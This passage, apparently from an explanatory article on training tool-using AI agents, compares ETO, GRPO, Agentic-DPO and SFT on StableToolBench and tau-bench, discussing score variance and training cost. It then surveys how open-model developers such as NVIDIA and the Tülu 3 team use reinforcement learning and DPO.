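| ETO | 85.3 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 91.3 | 94.1 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

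On StableToolBench, ETO beats GRPO with the two larger models and matches it at 2 billion parameters. The four attempts in a GRPO group often all earned the same reward, so larger groups might have raised GRPO's scores, though they would have required more compute.

On tau-bench, GRPO scores higher than ETO at every model size. With the 9-billion-parameter model, ETO averages 20.9, slightly below SFT, with a standard deviation of 11.8 across the three seeds. That spread means the best and worst runs were at least 20 points apart. ETO may have worked well in one run and badly in another, which makes the average a poor guide to either. A developer using ETO here would have to train several agents and choose among them on validation tasks.

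The simulated customer may be part of the problem, because its replies are random and the trajectory loss credits the agent for lucky ones. GRPO averages over this luck. But ETO beat SFT by more than 10 points with both smaller models in the same environment, so random replies can't be the whole explanation.

On tau-bench with the largest model, Agentic-DPO scores 41.4 ± 3.5 and GRPO scores 40.0 ± 2.5, which is too close to separate them. With the smaller models, Agentic-DPO leads by about 3 points. Much of its advantage over plain SFT on StableToolBench comes from varying the format of the training data, which accounts for 26 of the 34 points at 2 billion parameters. Varying the format matters much less on tau-bench, where nearly all of the 9-billion-parameter model's gain comes after SFT.

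The results for DFT, a reweighted form of SFT, give some support to methods that use only successes. DFT never trains on mistakes, yet with the largest model it scored 33.0 on tau-bench, 11 points above SFT. A better imitation loss may therefore provide part of the gain that seems to come from training on failures. Agentic-DPO still beat DFT in all six columns of the results table.

Contrasting right and wrong actions may also help an agent keep its general abilities. Chen and Yuille trained the 9-billion-parameter model on one collection of tool-use data and tested it on another benchmark without further training. On that benchmark's "Live" tasks, the model scored 56.1% before training, 51.5% after SFT and 57.2% after Agentic-DPO. SFT may have lowered the score by training the model to copy the experts' style along with their decisions, although Agentic-DPO's varied formats could also explain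 the difference between the two methods.

The methods differ most in training time. With the 9-billion-parameter model on tau-bench, one Agentic-DPO training step takes 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, and one GRPO step takes 13.6 times as long, because each GRPO step needs new conversations. Total training time also depends on the number of steps and, for Agentic-DPO, on the time needed to sample possible actions at the start of each round.

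Chen and Yuille don't give a figure for ETO, but counting attempts gives a rough idea. On WebShop, two rounds of ETO need 3,876 attempts and allow up to about 360 updates. GRPO with 32 tasks per update and four attempts at each task would need 46,080 attempts for as many updates, about twelve times the number ETO needs. This difference may not matter much in a fast text simulator, but it matters a great deal if each attempt takes ten minutes or calls a paid service.

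Chen and Yuille ran all the baselines themselves. Researchers usually know their own method's settings best, so a team that specializes in GRPO might have obtained higher scores with it. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that online training may still help on tasks that require exploration far beyond the expert trajectories.

### What developers of open models use

Developers reveal little about how they train agents. Peng and colleagues complain that even the best-known open models are released without the core training data or a working recipe, so any account of current practice is incomplete.

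The available evidence favours online reinforcement learning after SFT. *Explore More, Drift Less* describes PPO and its relatives as the dominant methods for training agents after SFT, with GRPO the most popular. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes reinforcement learning inside the software that lets an agent browse a code base, edit files and run tests. In each attempt, the agent tries to resolve one software issue, and the reward comes from compiling the code and running its tests. The report also finds that reinforcement learning in a simpler setting, without a full agent, improved the model's results as an agent.

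DPO is common in the training of open chat models, usually between SFT and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, follows this order, and *Agent-RLVR* cites Tülu 3's final stage as an example of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. But the DPO stage in Tülu 3 compares single responses, so it doesn't show that developers apply DPO to complete agent trajectories.

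Most published uses of DPO on agent trajectories come from research projects such as LiteCoder-Terminal and *Agent-RLVR*, which also apply DPO after SFT. The *Agent-RLVR* team, at the data company Scale AI, chose offline training partly because online training would have required more infrastructure. A large developer that already runs thousands of environments in parallel has less reason to train offline.
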